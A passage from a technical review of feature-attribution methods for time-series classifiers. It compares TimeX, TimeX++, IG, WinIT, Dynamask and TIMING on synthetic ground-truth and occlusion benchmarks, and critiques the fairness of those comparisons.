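| TimeX++ | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.947 | 0.660 |

TimeX++ scores highest on every dataset. Its largest relative gain over TimeX is on the ECG data, where it scores 40% higher, compared with 7% to 19% higher on the synthetic datasets.

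IG beats both WinIT and Dynamask on all five datasets, although it is the only method in the table that wasn't designed for time series. Queen and colleagues repeated the comparison on three of the datasets with a convolutional network and an LSTM, and IG beat WinIT in five of the six cases. The exception was SeqComb-MV with the LSTM, where WinIT scored 0.352 and IG 0.237.

On LowVar, IG and TimeX are effectively tied, because their scores differ by only 0.002, less than the standard error of either. This dataset may suit IG because the quiet stretch lies at 1.5 or −1.5, well away from IG's default baseline of zero. A quiet stretch at zero would be a much harder test for IG.

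TimeX has its largest advantage over IG on SeqComb-MV, where it scores more than twice as high. In the examples that Queen and colleagues show from SeqComb-UV, IG picks out only isolated points in each stretch of the ground truth, while TimeX highlights much more of it. They credit TimeX's penalty on jumps in the mask, which favours unbroken stretches like these. The penalty can't fully explain TimeX's lead, since TimeX also beats IG on FreqShapes, where the ground truth consists of separate spikes.

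As a check on AUPRC, Queen and colleagues measured intersection over union (IoU) on SeqComb-UV. IoU is the number of observations in both the highlighted set and the ground truth, divided by the number in either. TimeX scored 0.521, IG 0.375 and Dynamask 0.296, the same order as by AUPRC.

### Was the test fair to WinIT?

WinIT needs a prediction at every time step, but each series in these datasets has only one label. Queen and colleagues describe WinIT in an appendix without explaining how they adapted it. Liu and colleagues say only that they based the baselines on the published code for Dynamask and TimeX and kept the original settings.

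If WinIT had explained only the final output with its usual window of ten steps, it would have assigned importance to only the last 5% of a 200-step series. The rising and falling stretches of SeqComb-UV lie at random positions, so they would seldom fall in that window. WinIT's AUPRC would then be close to the 0.1 to 0.2 of a random map, but it was 0.457. Queen and colleagues therefore probably used a much longer window or gave the network incomplete series, and either would put WinIT at a disadvantage.

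WinIT gives most of the credit for a lasting change to the first reading after the change, so it may give low scores to the later part of a quiet stretch in LowVar. The ground truth counts the whole stretch as important, which may also explain part of WinIT's result of 0.167.

In the State experiment by Leung and colleagues, where only the moment of change counted, WinIT did far better than IG. So which method looks better depends partly on whether the ground truth includes only the start of a pattern or all of it. The results on the five datasets are a good reason not to use WinIT for classifying finished recordings, but they provide little evidence about hourly monitoring, the task it was made for.

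### How many times did anyone run these methods?

The scores and error margins for IG, Dynamask, WinIT and TimeX are identical in all three papers, apart from rounding in the latest one. New runs would have differed at least in the later decimal places, so the 2024 and 2026 papers almost certainly reprint the original figures. The matching scores therefore don't count as independent replications.

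Copying baselines is common and saves computing time, but it complicates the comparison here. Liu and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.992 for their FreqShapes transformer, compared with 0.972 in the original paper, and the scores for the other datasets also differ slightly, so they seem to have trained new transformers. If so, the results in the TimeX++ row come from explaining different networks than the results in the other rows. Two networks with the same architecture can learn to use different parts of a signal, so some of the difference between TimeX and TimeX++ could come from the networks.

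The error margins have a similar problem. Queen and colleagues call them standard errors, but Liu and colleagues call the same numbers standard deviations. With five splits of the data, a standard deviation is more than twice the standard error, so one of the labels must be wrong.

Liu and colleagues do give new figures for TimeX in an appendix, where the explained model is a convolutional network. The AUPRC values are as follows:

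| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX, original paper | 0.994 | 0.702 | 0.784 |
| TimeX, TimeX++ paper | 0.749 | 0.702 | 0.640 |
| TimeX++ | 0.913 | 0.782 | 0.673 |
| IG, TimeX++ paper | 0.991 | 0.598 | 0.495 |

TimeX does much worse on FreqShapes and the ECG data than in its own paper, while its score on SeqComb-MV is unchanged to the fourth decimal place. The appendix doesn't explain the drop. TimeX++ beats the new TimeX scores on all three datasets but would lose to the original scores on two. IG also beats TimeX++ on FreqShapes here, so TimeX++ doesn't come first on every dataset with this network, as it does in the main table.

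The scores for TimeX++ have also varied between research groups. In the TimePNS comparison by Ma and colleagues, TimeX++ scored slightly below TimeX on FreqShapes and SeqComb-MV and above it on LowVar. With a transformer, TimeX++ still seems at least comparable to TimeX, but how far it leads, and on some datasets whether it leads at all, depends on who trained the models.

### Signals that the network may not need

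Queen and colleagues chose tasks that a network can't solve by an obvious shortcut, and their transformers classify the synthetic data with F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.98. A network that accurate must use some of the inserted signal, but it doesn't have to use all of it, and the ground truth is correct only if it does.

In FreqShapes, a series of 50 steps can contain five spikes at intervals of ten. The class depends only on the spikes' direction and spacing, which the first two spikes reveal. If a network used only those two, a perfectly faithful map would highlight only them and miss 60% of the ground truth. A less faithful map that highlighted all five would have a higher AUPRC.

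The SeqComb datasets allow a similar shortcut. Two stretches together define the class, but no class contains exactly one stretch. A network could therefore identify the class with two rises by checking for at least one rise and no fall. Either rise would be enough, and the network would also depend on the absence of a fall, which has no location for a map to highlight.

Queen and colleagues recognise that the signals are redundant and conclude that recall matters less than precision. But the main comparison uses AUPRC, which also depends on recall, so the redundancy affects that comparison too.

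TimeX++ has its biggest lead on the ECG data, but that lead is also the hardest to interpret. When TimeX++ trains without label consistency, the only loss that involves the explained model, it keeps about four-fifths of its advantage over TimeX.

In their comparisons with the ground truth, none of the three papers includes a baseline that ignores the network, such as ranking observations by their distance from their sensor's average. This baseline would be a useful addition to the table because it might do quite well on data with prominent spikes. An explainer's AUPRC would count as evidence about the network only if it beat the baseline's score.

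### How tied scores inflate AUPRC

AUPRC can be misleadingly high when many observations share a score. Suppose a map gives every observation the same score, and 10% of the observations belong to the ground truth. The only cut-off highlights everything, so recall is 1 and precision is 0.10. By convention, the curve starts at recall 0 and precision 1. Joining the two points with a straight line gives an area of (1 + 0.10)/2 = 0.55, even though the map contains no information. Average precision, which doesn't interpolate between points, gives 0.10.

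This matters for Dynamask because its masks are nearly binary and so contain many ties. Leung and colleagues used the straight-line calculation in their main results, following the Dynamask paper, and tried the alternative in an appendix. Dynamask's slight lead over WinIT on State depended on the straight-line calculation. With the alternative, Dynamask's score fell from 0.278 to 0.038, while WinIT's stayed at 0.260 and FIT's fell from 0.230 to 0.194.

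The average rank of the correct observations also depends on how ties are ranked. Dynamask's average on State is 80 out of 600 if tied observations all receive the best rank in their group, and 180 if they share the middle rank. WinIT's average is 85 either way.

Dynamask's results on the two Spike datasets look doubtful for the same reason. Each series has 240 observations, only one of which is correct, so a map that gave every observation the same score would have an interpolated AUPRC of (1 + 1/240)/2 = 0.502. Dynamask scored 0.503 on Spike and 0.502 on Delayed Spike. Its maps may well have contained useful information, but these results don't show it, because a uniform map would have done about as well.

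Queen and colleagues don't specify how their AUPRC calculation handles ties. Tie handling is unlikely to affect TimeX or TimeX++, whose probabilities are rarely exactly equal, but it could change the order of Dynamask and WinIT on SeqComb-MV and the ECG data, where Dynamask is slightly ahead. Ties would also be a problem if someone scored the final binary masks of TimeX++ instead of its probabilities.

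### New planted signals and independent tests

Researchers who want to plant signals of their own usually write the code from scratch, which makes studies hard to compare. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, offers a shared tool for this. The Python package builds each series as a sum:

$$x = n + f$$

Here n is a background, such as random noise, a random walk or a seasonal cycle, and f is a pattern that is zero outside a chosen window. The package records the window as the ground truth. It can place the window at random so that a network can't learn the class from the position alone. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* used the same design and also placed the window at random. In the package's main example, each series has 100 time steps and the pattern takes up 30 of them. The pattern is a single smooth pulse in one class and a burst of oscillation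 in the other.

The main benefit is that a researcher can change the length of the pattern or the type of background while keeping everything else the same. The researcher can also publish the settings so that others can generate the same data. The five standard datasets differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why a method does well on one and badly on another.

The package can also adjust AUPRC for the share of observations in the ground truth. This would help with the table above, where IG appears to do better on SeqComb-UV (0.576) than on SeqComb-MV (0.330). A random map would score 0.1 to 0.2 on SeqComb-UV and 0.025 to 0.05 on SeqComb-MV, so IG's score on SeqComb-MV is higher relative to chance. The package also includes the pointing game, which checks only whether the highest-scored time step lies in the ground truth. This measure is crude, but it doesn't penalise a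 faithful map for leaving out redundant parts of a signal.

The additive design can't easily reproduce LowVar, because adding a fixed pattern to random noise doesn't reduce the noise's variance. Baer also warns that generated data can contain unintended differences between the classes, which a network may use instead of the planted pattern. The package's example may have this problem. It rescales the data to z-scores, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If it does so separately for each series, a pulse that rises above the background will push the rest of the series slightly below zero, whereas an oscillation that goes equally far up and down won't. A network could then use the background to help identify the class, although the background is marked as irrelevant in the ground truth.

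Baer presents the tool without testing any explanation methods on it, so it doesn't yet provide evidence about TimeX or TimeX++. Other groups have published scores for the two methods, but it is often unclear whether they ran the methods themselves. Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) propose *TimeSliver*, a classifier that combines segments linearly and can therefore score the time steps behind its own predictions. They report AUPRC values of 0.59, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.95 for TimeX++ on four synthetic datasets. The last three match the 2024 figures after rounding and may have been copied from them. The first is lower than any score Liu and colleagues reported for TimeX++ on synthetic data with a transformer. TimeSliver explains its own network, while TimeX++ explains a separate one, so a difference between their scores may reflect what the two networks learned.

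Huang and colleagues ran the clearest independent test, trying TimeX and TimeX++ on planted patterns they had created for ShapeX, a competing method. (Their ECG scores for TimeX and TimeX++ match those of Liu and colleagues and are probably copies.) On the planted patterns, IG beat both methods with two of the three networks tested, and Huang and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour IG. The results suggest that the large lead of TimeX and TimeX++ over IG on the original datasets doesn't reliably carry over to new signals and other networks.

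## What happens to predictions when the highlighted points are removed?

Most recordings have no ground truth, so researchers usually test importance maps by removing observations and running the explained model again. The advantage of these occlusion tests over comparisons with a planted signal is that the result comes from the explained model itself. But the result also depends on how the test removes observations, which can matter more than the choice of explanation method.

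### Two directions

An occlusion test can remove either the lowest-scored observations, in which case performance should hold up if the map is good, or the highest-scored ones, in which case performance should fall quickly. The first resembles a test of sufficiency and the second a test of necessity, so a map can pass one and fail the other. For the classifier that accepts either of two signs of a heart attack, a map that highlights only one sign passes the first test and fails the second. For a classifier that requires both signs, the same map fails the first and passes the second.

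Researchers also have to choose how to measure the effect of a removal. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so if a removal raised every patient's predicted risk by 0.1, the AUC wouldn't change. The average absolute change in the prediction would be 0.1, and researchers can calculate it without labels. Both measures can miss effects that cancel when many observations are removed together. Newer step-by-step measures address this problem.

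### WinIT on intensive-care data

Leung and colleagues removed the highest-scored readings from MIMIC-III, which covers about 40,000 patients. The explained model was a GRU that predicted death from 48 hourly readings of 8 vital signs and 20 laboratory measurements. On intact test data its AUC was 0.81, where 0.5 means guessing. In one version of the test, they ranked the readings of all test patients together and removed the top 5%, so patients with many high scores lost more readings than others. In the other, they removed the top 50 of each patient's 1,344 readings. Higher numbers are better in this table:

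| Method | AUC drop, top 5% | AUC drop, top 50 per patient | Change in prediction, top 50 per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.079 |
| Dynamask | 0.068 | 0.082 | 0.076 |
| FIT | 0.066 | 0.073 | 0.070 |
| Augmented feature occlusion | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.047 | 0.067 | 0.057 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.027 |
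| IG | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.027 |

Removing WinIT's top 5% lowers the AUC to about 0.71, while removing IG's leaves it at about 0.79. WinIT also clearly leads Dynamask in the first column, but in the last column the two differ by less than their standard deviations of 0.004.

### How much does one flagged reading remove?

Part of the gap between WinIT and IG comes from how the test removes a reading. Leung and colleagues follow Tonekaboni and colleagues and replace the flagged reading and every later reading from that sensor with the value just before the flagged one, so that later readings can't repeat the removed information. They call this END masking and compare it with two alternatives. STD masking stops once the real readings differ from the flagged one by more than a set amount, which is one standard deviation in their experiments. STD-BAL applies the same rule but works down the ranking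 until it has masked a fixed number of readings.

Suppose a patient's heart rate over eight hours is 80, 80, 120, 122, 118, 90, 85 and 84, with a standard deviation of 20 for this sensor. One map flags the rise at hour 3 and another flags hour 7:

| Strategy | Hour 3 flagged | Hour 7 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| END | 80, 80, **80, 80, 80, 80, 80, 80** | 80, 80, 120, 122, 118, 90, **90, 90** |
| STD | 80, 80, **80, 80, 80**, 90, 85, 84 | 80, 80, 120, 122, 118, 90, **90, 90** |

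END masks six readings for the first map and two for the second. STD masks only three for the first map, because the reading of 90 at hour 6 is 30 below the flagged 120, and still masks two for the second. If STD-BAL allows six masked readings in total, a map whose flagged readings each mask three can use only its top two, while a map whose flagged readings each mask two can use its top three. This equalises the data lost but disadvantages maps that flag information spread over many time steps.

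The imbalance under END can be very large. Fifty readings picked at random would mask about half of a patient's record, while fifty from the last two hours would mask at most 56 values. The published table has no row for random readings, so we can't tell how much of each method's result comes from the amount of data masked.

IG and the other gradient methods mostly flagged recent readings. Leung and colleagues suggest that this is because gradients in a recurrent network tend to shrink over many time steps, a problem known as vanishing gradients. But a small gradient may also mean that the network retains little information from the older readings. In that case IG's map would be right, but END would still penalise it. END also resembles WinIT's calculation, which replaces all of a sensor's readings from a given hour up to the prediction.

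Under END, FIT and both occlusion methods beat all the gradient methods. Under STD and STD-BAL, the order of these two groups changes. WinIT stays first under all three strategies, although its AUC drop for the top 5% shrinks from 0.098 to 0.078 under STD. The results are similar when the explained model is a deeper GRU, an LSTM or a convolutional network. WinIT's first place on this dataset therefore looks fairly robust, but the size of its lead over IG depends on the masking strategy. The three strategies differ in how much they remove, but all of them replace the removed values with the last earlier reading.

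### TimeX on seizures, movements and boilers

Queen and colleagues reversed the test by removing growing proportions of the lowest-scored observations. They compared TimeX with Dynamask and a random order on the Epilepsy (seizure detection), PAM (physical activity recognition) and Boiler (mechanical fault detection) datasets. TimeX did at least as well as Dynamask on all three, and both beat the random order.

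The large gap was on Boiler, where the AUC was on average 27.8% higher with TimeX than with Dynamask. The biggest difference was 37.4%, when three-quarters of the observations were removed. If TimeX had preserved the model's full intact-data AUC of 0.834 at that point, the AUC with Dynamask would have been about 0.61. The model explained on Boiler was also the weakest, as the AUC on intact data was 0.939 for Epilepsy and 0.979 for PAM.

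Queen and colleagues think the gap is probably related to the weaker model. They suggest that TimeX works better with it because TimeX matches both the model's embeddings and its predictions, whereas Dynamask uses only the predictions. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and a large lead on the least accurate of three models is limited evidence of a general advantage.

The test provides some evidence against the objection that TimeX explains only its copy of the model, because the original model processes the masked series. TimeX's maps kept the information that model uses at least as well as Dynamask's did, even though Dynamask fits its masks directly to the original. However, the test favours TimeX because it removes observations the same way TimeX's training does, whereas Dynamask blends them with neighbouring values. The comparison also leaves out IG, which had beaten Dynamask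 on all five datasets with a ground truth.

### Masking the top 10% with TimeX++

Liu and colleagues repeated this test and reported that TimeX++ did best on all three datasets and varied less between runs than TimeX. On Epilepsy, performance didn't decline as they removed more of the lowest-scored observations.

They also removed the highest-scored 10% of observations on five datasets, adding Wafer and Freezer from the UCR archive. They replaced the removed values with either the sensor's average or zero. Lower numbers are better in this table:

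| Method | Replacement | PAM | Epilepsy | Boiler | Wafer | Freezer | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Average | 0.979 | 0.939 | 0.814 | 0.993 | 0.772 | 7.2 |
| Random | Zero | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.895 | 0.992 | 0.775 | 7.8 |
| Dynamask | Average | 0.778 | 0.816 | 0.808 | 0.488 | 0.452 | 4.6 |
| Dynamask | Zero | 0.777 | 0.361 | 0.555 | 0.488 | 0.355 | 3.6 |
| TimeX | Average | 0.749 | 0.852 | 0.563 | 0.463 | 0.469 | 4.4 |
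| TimeX | Zero | 0.754 | 0.454 | 0.416 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 3.6 |
| TimeX++ | Average | 0.717 | 0.845 | 0.385 | 0.410 | 0.379 | 2.8 |
| TimeX++ | Zero | 0.775 | 0.355 | 0.361 | 0.400 | 0.377 | 2.0 |

The scores appear to be AUCs. Removing a random tenth of the observations leaves PAM at 0.979 and Epilepsy at 0.939, the same values that Queen and colleagues reported for their intact models. Those observations therefore seem to add almost no information to the rest, so removing points in random order is an easy baseline to beat.

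TimeX++ has the best average rank. When every method replaces the removed points with the same values, either averages or zeros, it comes first in seven of ten comparisons. Liu and colleagues describe it as consistently better, but Dynamask wins on Epilepsy with averages and on Freezer with zeros, and TimeX wins on PAM with zeros. The standard deviations are often large, up to 0.267 for Dynamask on Wafer. The margin exceeds the standard deviations of both methods involved in only two of TimeX++'s seven wins: Boiler with averages and, barely, Wafer with zeros.

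The ranks compare all eight rows, so they mix the effect of the method with that of the replacement value. They also don't quite match the printed scores, which would give TimeX++ slightly better ranks of 2.6 and 1.8. Liu and colleagues add another Friedman test, which again shows only that at least one method differs from the others, and this time the random order is included as a method.

Two pairs of entries need checking because their scores and standard deviations are identical. With zeros, TimeX has 0.4646 ± 0.0574 on both Wafer and Freezer. Dynamask on Epilepsy and TimeX++ on Boiler both have 0.3612 ± 0.0725. The table has no row for IG or WinIT, so it can't show whether TimeX++ does better than either in this test.

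The replacement value often matters more than the method. On Epilepsy, switching from averages to zeros lowers the score by about 0.4 to 0.5 for all three methods, while the methods differ by at most 0.1. Many scores are also below 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing. Losing information should bring the AUC towards 0.5, so a lower value means that either the remaining observations or the replacement values point towards the wrong class. Liu and colleagues suggest that zeros may suit these classifiers better, but the bigger drop doesn't necessarily mean that zeros give a better measurement.

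### Zeros, noise and the predicted class

Baer et al. studied replacement values directly. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on four UCR datasets and applied five general-purpose attribution methods. Their measure, the degradation score, combines both directions of the occlusion test:

$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(q_i^{\text{lowest first}}-q_i^{\text{highest first}}\bigr)$$

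Here q is the probability of the class after i removal steps, and m is the number of steps. If removing the highest-scored 20% of a series lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.30, and removing the lowest-scored 20% lowers it only to 0.90, the difference at that step is 0.60. A score near 0 means the order of removal makes no difference, and a negative score means the lowest-scored observations matter more than the highest-scored ones.

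On Wafer, with InceptionTime as the explained model, the replacement value reversed the order of three methods:

| Method | Gaussian noise | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 0.177 | 0.050 |
| IG | −0.098 | 0.079 |
| Feature occlusion | −0.204 | 0.278 |

Both columns use the same maps and network, but feature occlusion appears to get importance backwards if tested only with noise, and to be the best of the three if tested only with zeros.

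Averages over a dataset can also hide large differences between classes. Baer et al. therefore subtract a penalty, which for two classes is half the difference between their scores. When both classes have the same number of samples, as in their experiments, the result is simply the score of the worse class:

$$\frac{\mathrm{DS}_0+\mathrm{DS}_1}{2}-\frac{|\mathrm{DS}_0-\mathrm{DS}_1|}{2}=\min(\mathrm{DS}_0,\mathrm{DS}_1)$$

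On FordA, a dataset of engine-sensor recordings, IG had an average score of 0.173 when the classifier was InceptionTime and zeros replaced the removed points. The adjusted score was 0.000, so one class scored about 0.35 and the other about zero. The replacement values with the best averages often had the largest differences between classes. Changing the constant didn't solve the problem. On the similar FordB dataset, feature occlusion had an adjusted score of 0.039 when the replacement was 0.5 and −0.076 when it was −1.

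Baer et al. attribute these differences to the classifier having learned to associate particular values with particular classes. Another possible explanation is that one class may have no distinguishing feature to remove. If "normal heartbeat" means no abnormal signs, deleting parts of a normal trace shouldn't make it look abnormal, however good the map is. Baer et al. recommend reporting each class separately, which at least makes such cases visible. They also suggest testing each series with several replacement values that push the prediction towards different classes.

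*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* investigates the cause using eight synthetic datasets. Both classes contain the same kind of pattern, but it is twice as tall or twice as long in class 1. The maps recovered the planted pattern better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was better for class 0 in six. Across individual series, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

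One case suggests how the degradation score may mislead. A ResNet classified series as containing a low wave or a tall wave, and IG explained its predictions. When zeros replaced the removed observations, the score was 0.778 for the low wave and −0.067 for the tall one. A score of 0.778 is possible only if the probability of "low wave" averaged at most 0.22 while the highest-scored observations were being removed. But deleting parts of a low wave can't turn it into a tall one, so the network was probably also responding to the zeros or to the background. The high score is therefore weak evidence that IG had found the wave.

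Neither study tested WinIT, TimeX or TimeX++, but their results are a reason for caution about the top-10% table, whose scores are averaged over classes and differ so much between the two replacement values.

### Generated replacements

Realistic replacement values might seem to solve the problem. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, propose a method that divides a series into named regions, such as the QRS complex, and scores them with a two-level version of the Shapley value. When it removes a region, a generator produces a plausible substitute. They compared GRAIL with twelve other methods, using both generated substitutes and a fixed form of replacement that makes no attempt at realism. The score is the rank correlation between the importance that a map gives to a region and the change in the model's output when the test removes that region:

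| Method | Synthetic data: fixed | Synthetic data: generated | ECG: fixed | ECG: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | −0.184 | 0.872 | 0.374 | 0.828 |
| IG | 0.568 | −0.288 | 0.426 | 0.518 |
| Dynamask | 0.083 | −0.114 | 0.366 | 0.616 |
| WindowSHAP (equal windows) | 0.548 | −0.298 | 0.506 | 0.625 |

On the synthetic data, GRAIL had a negative score with fixed replacements and a positive one with generated replacements, while all twelve other methods showed the reverse. On the ECG data, IG scored better than Dynamask with fixed replacements but worse with generated ones. Menadjiev and colleagues warn that a test favours methods that remove evidence the same way it does, so they report both scores.

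The warning applies to GRAIL too, since the generated test uses the same kind of replacement as the method. The GRAIL paper reports that its generator fits the synthetic data worse than the ECG data, so the reversal on the synthetic data doesn't show that the generated scores are more accurate. The paper also says that GRAIL still wins on real data with fixed replacements, but eight of the twelve other methods score higher than GRAIL on the ECG data in that test. The comparison leaves out WinIT, TimeX and TimeX++, so it doesn't show whether those methods would still lead in occlusion tests with a different replacement.

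## Do simple gradient methods do better under other measures?

Leung and colleagues found that removing WinIT's 50 highest-scored readings changed a mortality model's predictions about three times as much as removing IG's. Jang and colleagues also tested a GRU on MIMIC-III with 50 removals, but by their measure, removing IG's readings had 17 times the effect of removing WinIT's. The first test used END masking, which replaces each removed reading with an earlier one, while the second used zeros. The tests also add up the effects of many removals differently, and Jang and colleagues argue that the usual way hides how well IG works.

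### Signed and unsigned scores

A positive IG score means that the observation raised the probability of the predicted class relative to the baseline, and a negative score means that it lowered it. WinIT, Dynamask, TimeX and TimeX++ measure only how much an observation matters, not whether it raised or lowered that probability. A comparison with them can therefore rank observations by their signed IG scores, from most positive to most negative, or by the absolute values of those scores.

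Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.8 risk of death. A high lactate level adds 0.2 to the risk, and a healthy blood pressure subtracts 0.2. Unsigned IG ranks both readings at the top. Removing them together leaves the risk at 0.8, so IG's map looks useless even though both readings matter. A map that highlights only the lactate scores better, because removing it lowers the risk to 0.6.

Keeping the signs of IG's scores makes a large difference on real data. When Jang and colleagues removed the observations that signed IG ranked highest, the model kept its original prediction for 85.5% of patients, compared with 99.1% for TimeX++. Lower is better in this test, and signed IG had the lowest share of any method. In their fuller comparison, unsigned IG, whose scores differ from signed IG's only in sign, had a share of 97.4%, about the same as several other methods.

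Jang and colleagues also found that recent mask methods tend to give zero importance to observations that count against the prediction. This would follow from training the mask to preserve the predicted label, because keeping evidence for a different label does not help with that.

### How CPD and CPP work

Their solution is to remove observations one at a time and add up the size of every change. Cumulative prediction difference (CPD) does this for the K highest-scored observations:

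$$\mathrm{CPD}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\bigl\lVert F(x^{\uparrow}_{k})-F(x^{\uparrow}_{k+1})\bigr\rVert_1$$

F gives the class probabilities, and x<sup>↑</sup><sub>k</sub> is the series without its k highest-scored observations. The double bars again stand for the sum of absolute differences over the classes.

In the example, removing the lactate reading lowers the risk of death from 0.8 to 0.6, and then removing the blood pressure raises it back to 0.8. The difference between start and end is 0. But each step changes the probabilities of both death and survival by 0.2, which adds 0.4 to the CPD, so the CPD after two steps is 0.8.

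CPD is like the total distance a person walks, while the plain difference is like how far they end up from where they started. CPD can't be smaller than the plain difference, and with two classes they are equal only if the prediction never reverses direction.

Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) is the same sum for the K lowest-scored observations. A low CPP is good because removing unimportant observations should hardly change the prediction.

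### Results on MIMIC-III

Jang and colleagues compared 13 existing methods with TIMING, their own extension of IG. Three of the 13 are new here. LIME fits a simple linear model to the explained model's outputs on altered inputs. Extrmask learns the replacement values together with the mask, and ContraLSP trains sparse masks with a contrastive loss. All the scores in the table are unsigned, and zeros replace the removed readings:

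| Method | CPD, 50 removed | CPD, 100 removed | Predictions unchanged, top 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.505 | 0.975 |
| IG | 0.342 | 0.469 | 0.974 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.975 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 0.281 | 0.932 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.142 | 0.189 | 0.974 |
| Augmented feature occlusion | 0.120 | 0.177 | 0.975 |
| LIME | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.988 |
| TimeX | 0.064 | 0.101 | 0.974 |
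| Dynamask | 0.052 | 0.079 | 0.974 |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | 0.051 | 0.987 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.989 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.991 |
| FIT | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.991 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.921 |

IG has the highest CPD of the existing methods, about five times that of TimeX and 13 times that of TimeX++. DeepLIFT also gives signed scores, but its CPD is less than half of IG's and lower than Extrmask's. IG also had a higher CPD than TimeX and TimeX++ with a transformer (0.103, against 0.049 for TimeX and 0.029 for TimeX++) and with a convolutional network (0.925, against 0.275 and 0.329).

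ContraLSP is best in the last column and worst in the other two. This is partly because increases and decreases in the model's confidence cancel out. Removing IG's top 20% of readings lowered confidence by an average of only 0.001, compared with 0.234 for Extrmask, even though confidence changed more in total as IG's readings were removed.

But the columns also differ in how many readings are removed. Fifty readings are about 3% of a patient's 1,536, while 20% is 307. A nearly binary mask may give hundreds of readings almost the same high score, so the choice of the first 50 is close to arbitrary. Such a mask could do badly on CPD at K = 50 even if the full set of highlighted readings were good. With the convolutional network, removing ContraLSP's top 20% changed 42% of the predictions, against 9.5% for IG, yet ContraLSP's CPD for the first 50 readings was only 0.132. Someone who can inspect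 only a few readings needs a good ranking, which CPD tests, but a mask may be better for someone who wants all the evidence for a diagnosis.

### Where IG does not win

Jang and colleagues repeated the test on six datasets, removing the top 10% of observations. The CPD values with zeros as the replacement were as follows:

| Method | MIMIC-III | PAM | Boiler | Epilepsy | Wafer | Freezer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
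| TIMING | 0.597 | 0.602 | 1.578 | 0.060 | 0.674 | 0.409 |
| IG | 0.549 | 0.573 | 0.752 | 0.054 | 0.500 | 0.405 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.522 | 0.518 | 0.747 | 0.054 | 0.485 | 0.397 |
| Extrmask | 0.305 | 0.380 | 0.400 | 0.029 | 0.202 | 0.176 |
| Augmented feature occlusion | 0.227 | 0.200 | 0.349 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.143 |
| TimeX++ | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.208 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.216 |
| ContraLSP | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.496 | 0.016 | 0.121 | 0.176 |

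IG beats TimeX++ on all six datasets, whether zeros or averages replace the removed values. GradientSHAP ties with IG on Epilepsy and is slightly ahead of it on MIMIC-III with averages, at 0.250 against 0.243. Wafer and Freezer have identical scores under both replacements, probably because their averages are about zero, so using averages doesn't provide a second test for them.

The TimeX++ result on Wafer is hard to reconcile with earlier work. A CPD of 0.000 means that removing a tenth of the series hardly changed the predictions. Liu and colleagues removed the same share from Wafer and reported that the score fell to about 0.40, compared with 0.99 for random removal. The two groups may have explained different kinds of network, or TimeX++ may have failed to train in one of the studies. On Epilepsy, even IG's top observations moved one class's probability by a total of only 0.027, so this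 classifier is poorly suited to comparing methods.

IG also doesn't lead on the two synthetic datasets. On Switch-Feature, where a hidden state determines which of three sensors affects the label, IG ties with GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT at a CPD of 0.196, and LIME has 0.195. On State, no method scores higher than LIME, which has 0.163. Extrmask and ContraLSP recover the planted signal on Switch-Feature better than IG. Extrmask's area under the precision curve is 0.978 and IG's is 0.918, but IG's CPD of 0.196 is higher than Extrmask's 0.174.

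Jang and colleagues' objection that a model may not use the planted signal applies here, but it doesn't show that CPD is the better measure. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* reports similar disagreements but suggests the opposite, that how much a model's prediction changes when features are removed may be a poor test of whether a map locates the right features.

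### TIMING holds segments in place

TIMING breaks the relations between earlier and later values that IG's path preserves. It holds randomly chosen segments at their true values while the rest of the series grows from zero:

$$\mathrm{TIMING}_{t,d}(x)=\mathbb{E}_M\left[x_{t,d}\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(\alpha M\odot x+(1-M)\odot x\bigr)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha\;\middle|\;M_{t,d}=1\right]$$

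The mask M is 1 for observations that grow and 0 for those that stay fixed. TIMING averages each observation's score over only the masks in which it grows. In practice, it draws new segments at every point where it computes a gradient, so it doesn't need a separate IG calculation for each mask. On MIMIC-III, it draws 50 segments by default, each covering 10 to 48 hours of one sensor's readings. This keeps more than half of a patient's readings fixed.

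The earlier example of the smaller of two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, shows the effect. IG gives the scores (1, 0). Suppose TIMING holds each input fixed half the time. When x₁ grows, it scores 1 whether or not x₂ is held fixed. When x₂ grows, it scores 0 if x₁ grows with it and 1 if x₁ is held at 1. Averaging these cases, TIMING gives (1, 0.5), which reflects the output's dependence on x₂ that IG misses.

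The two scores add up to 1.5, but the output is 1, so TIMING lacks completeness. Jang and colleagues prove this in general, and also prove that TIMING keeps two other properties of IG. The first is sensitivity, which means that if the input and the baseline differ in only one observation and their outputs differ, that observation gets a nonzero score. The second is implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores.

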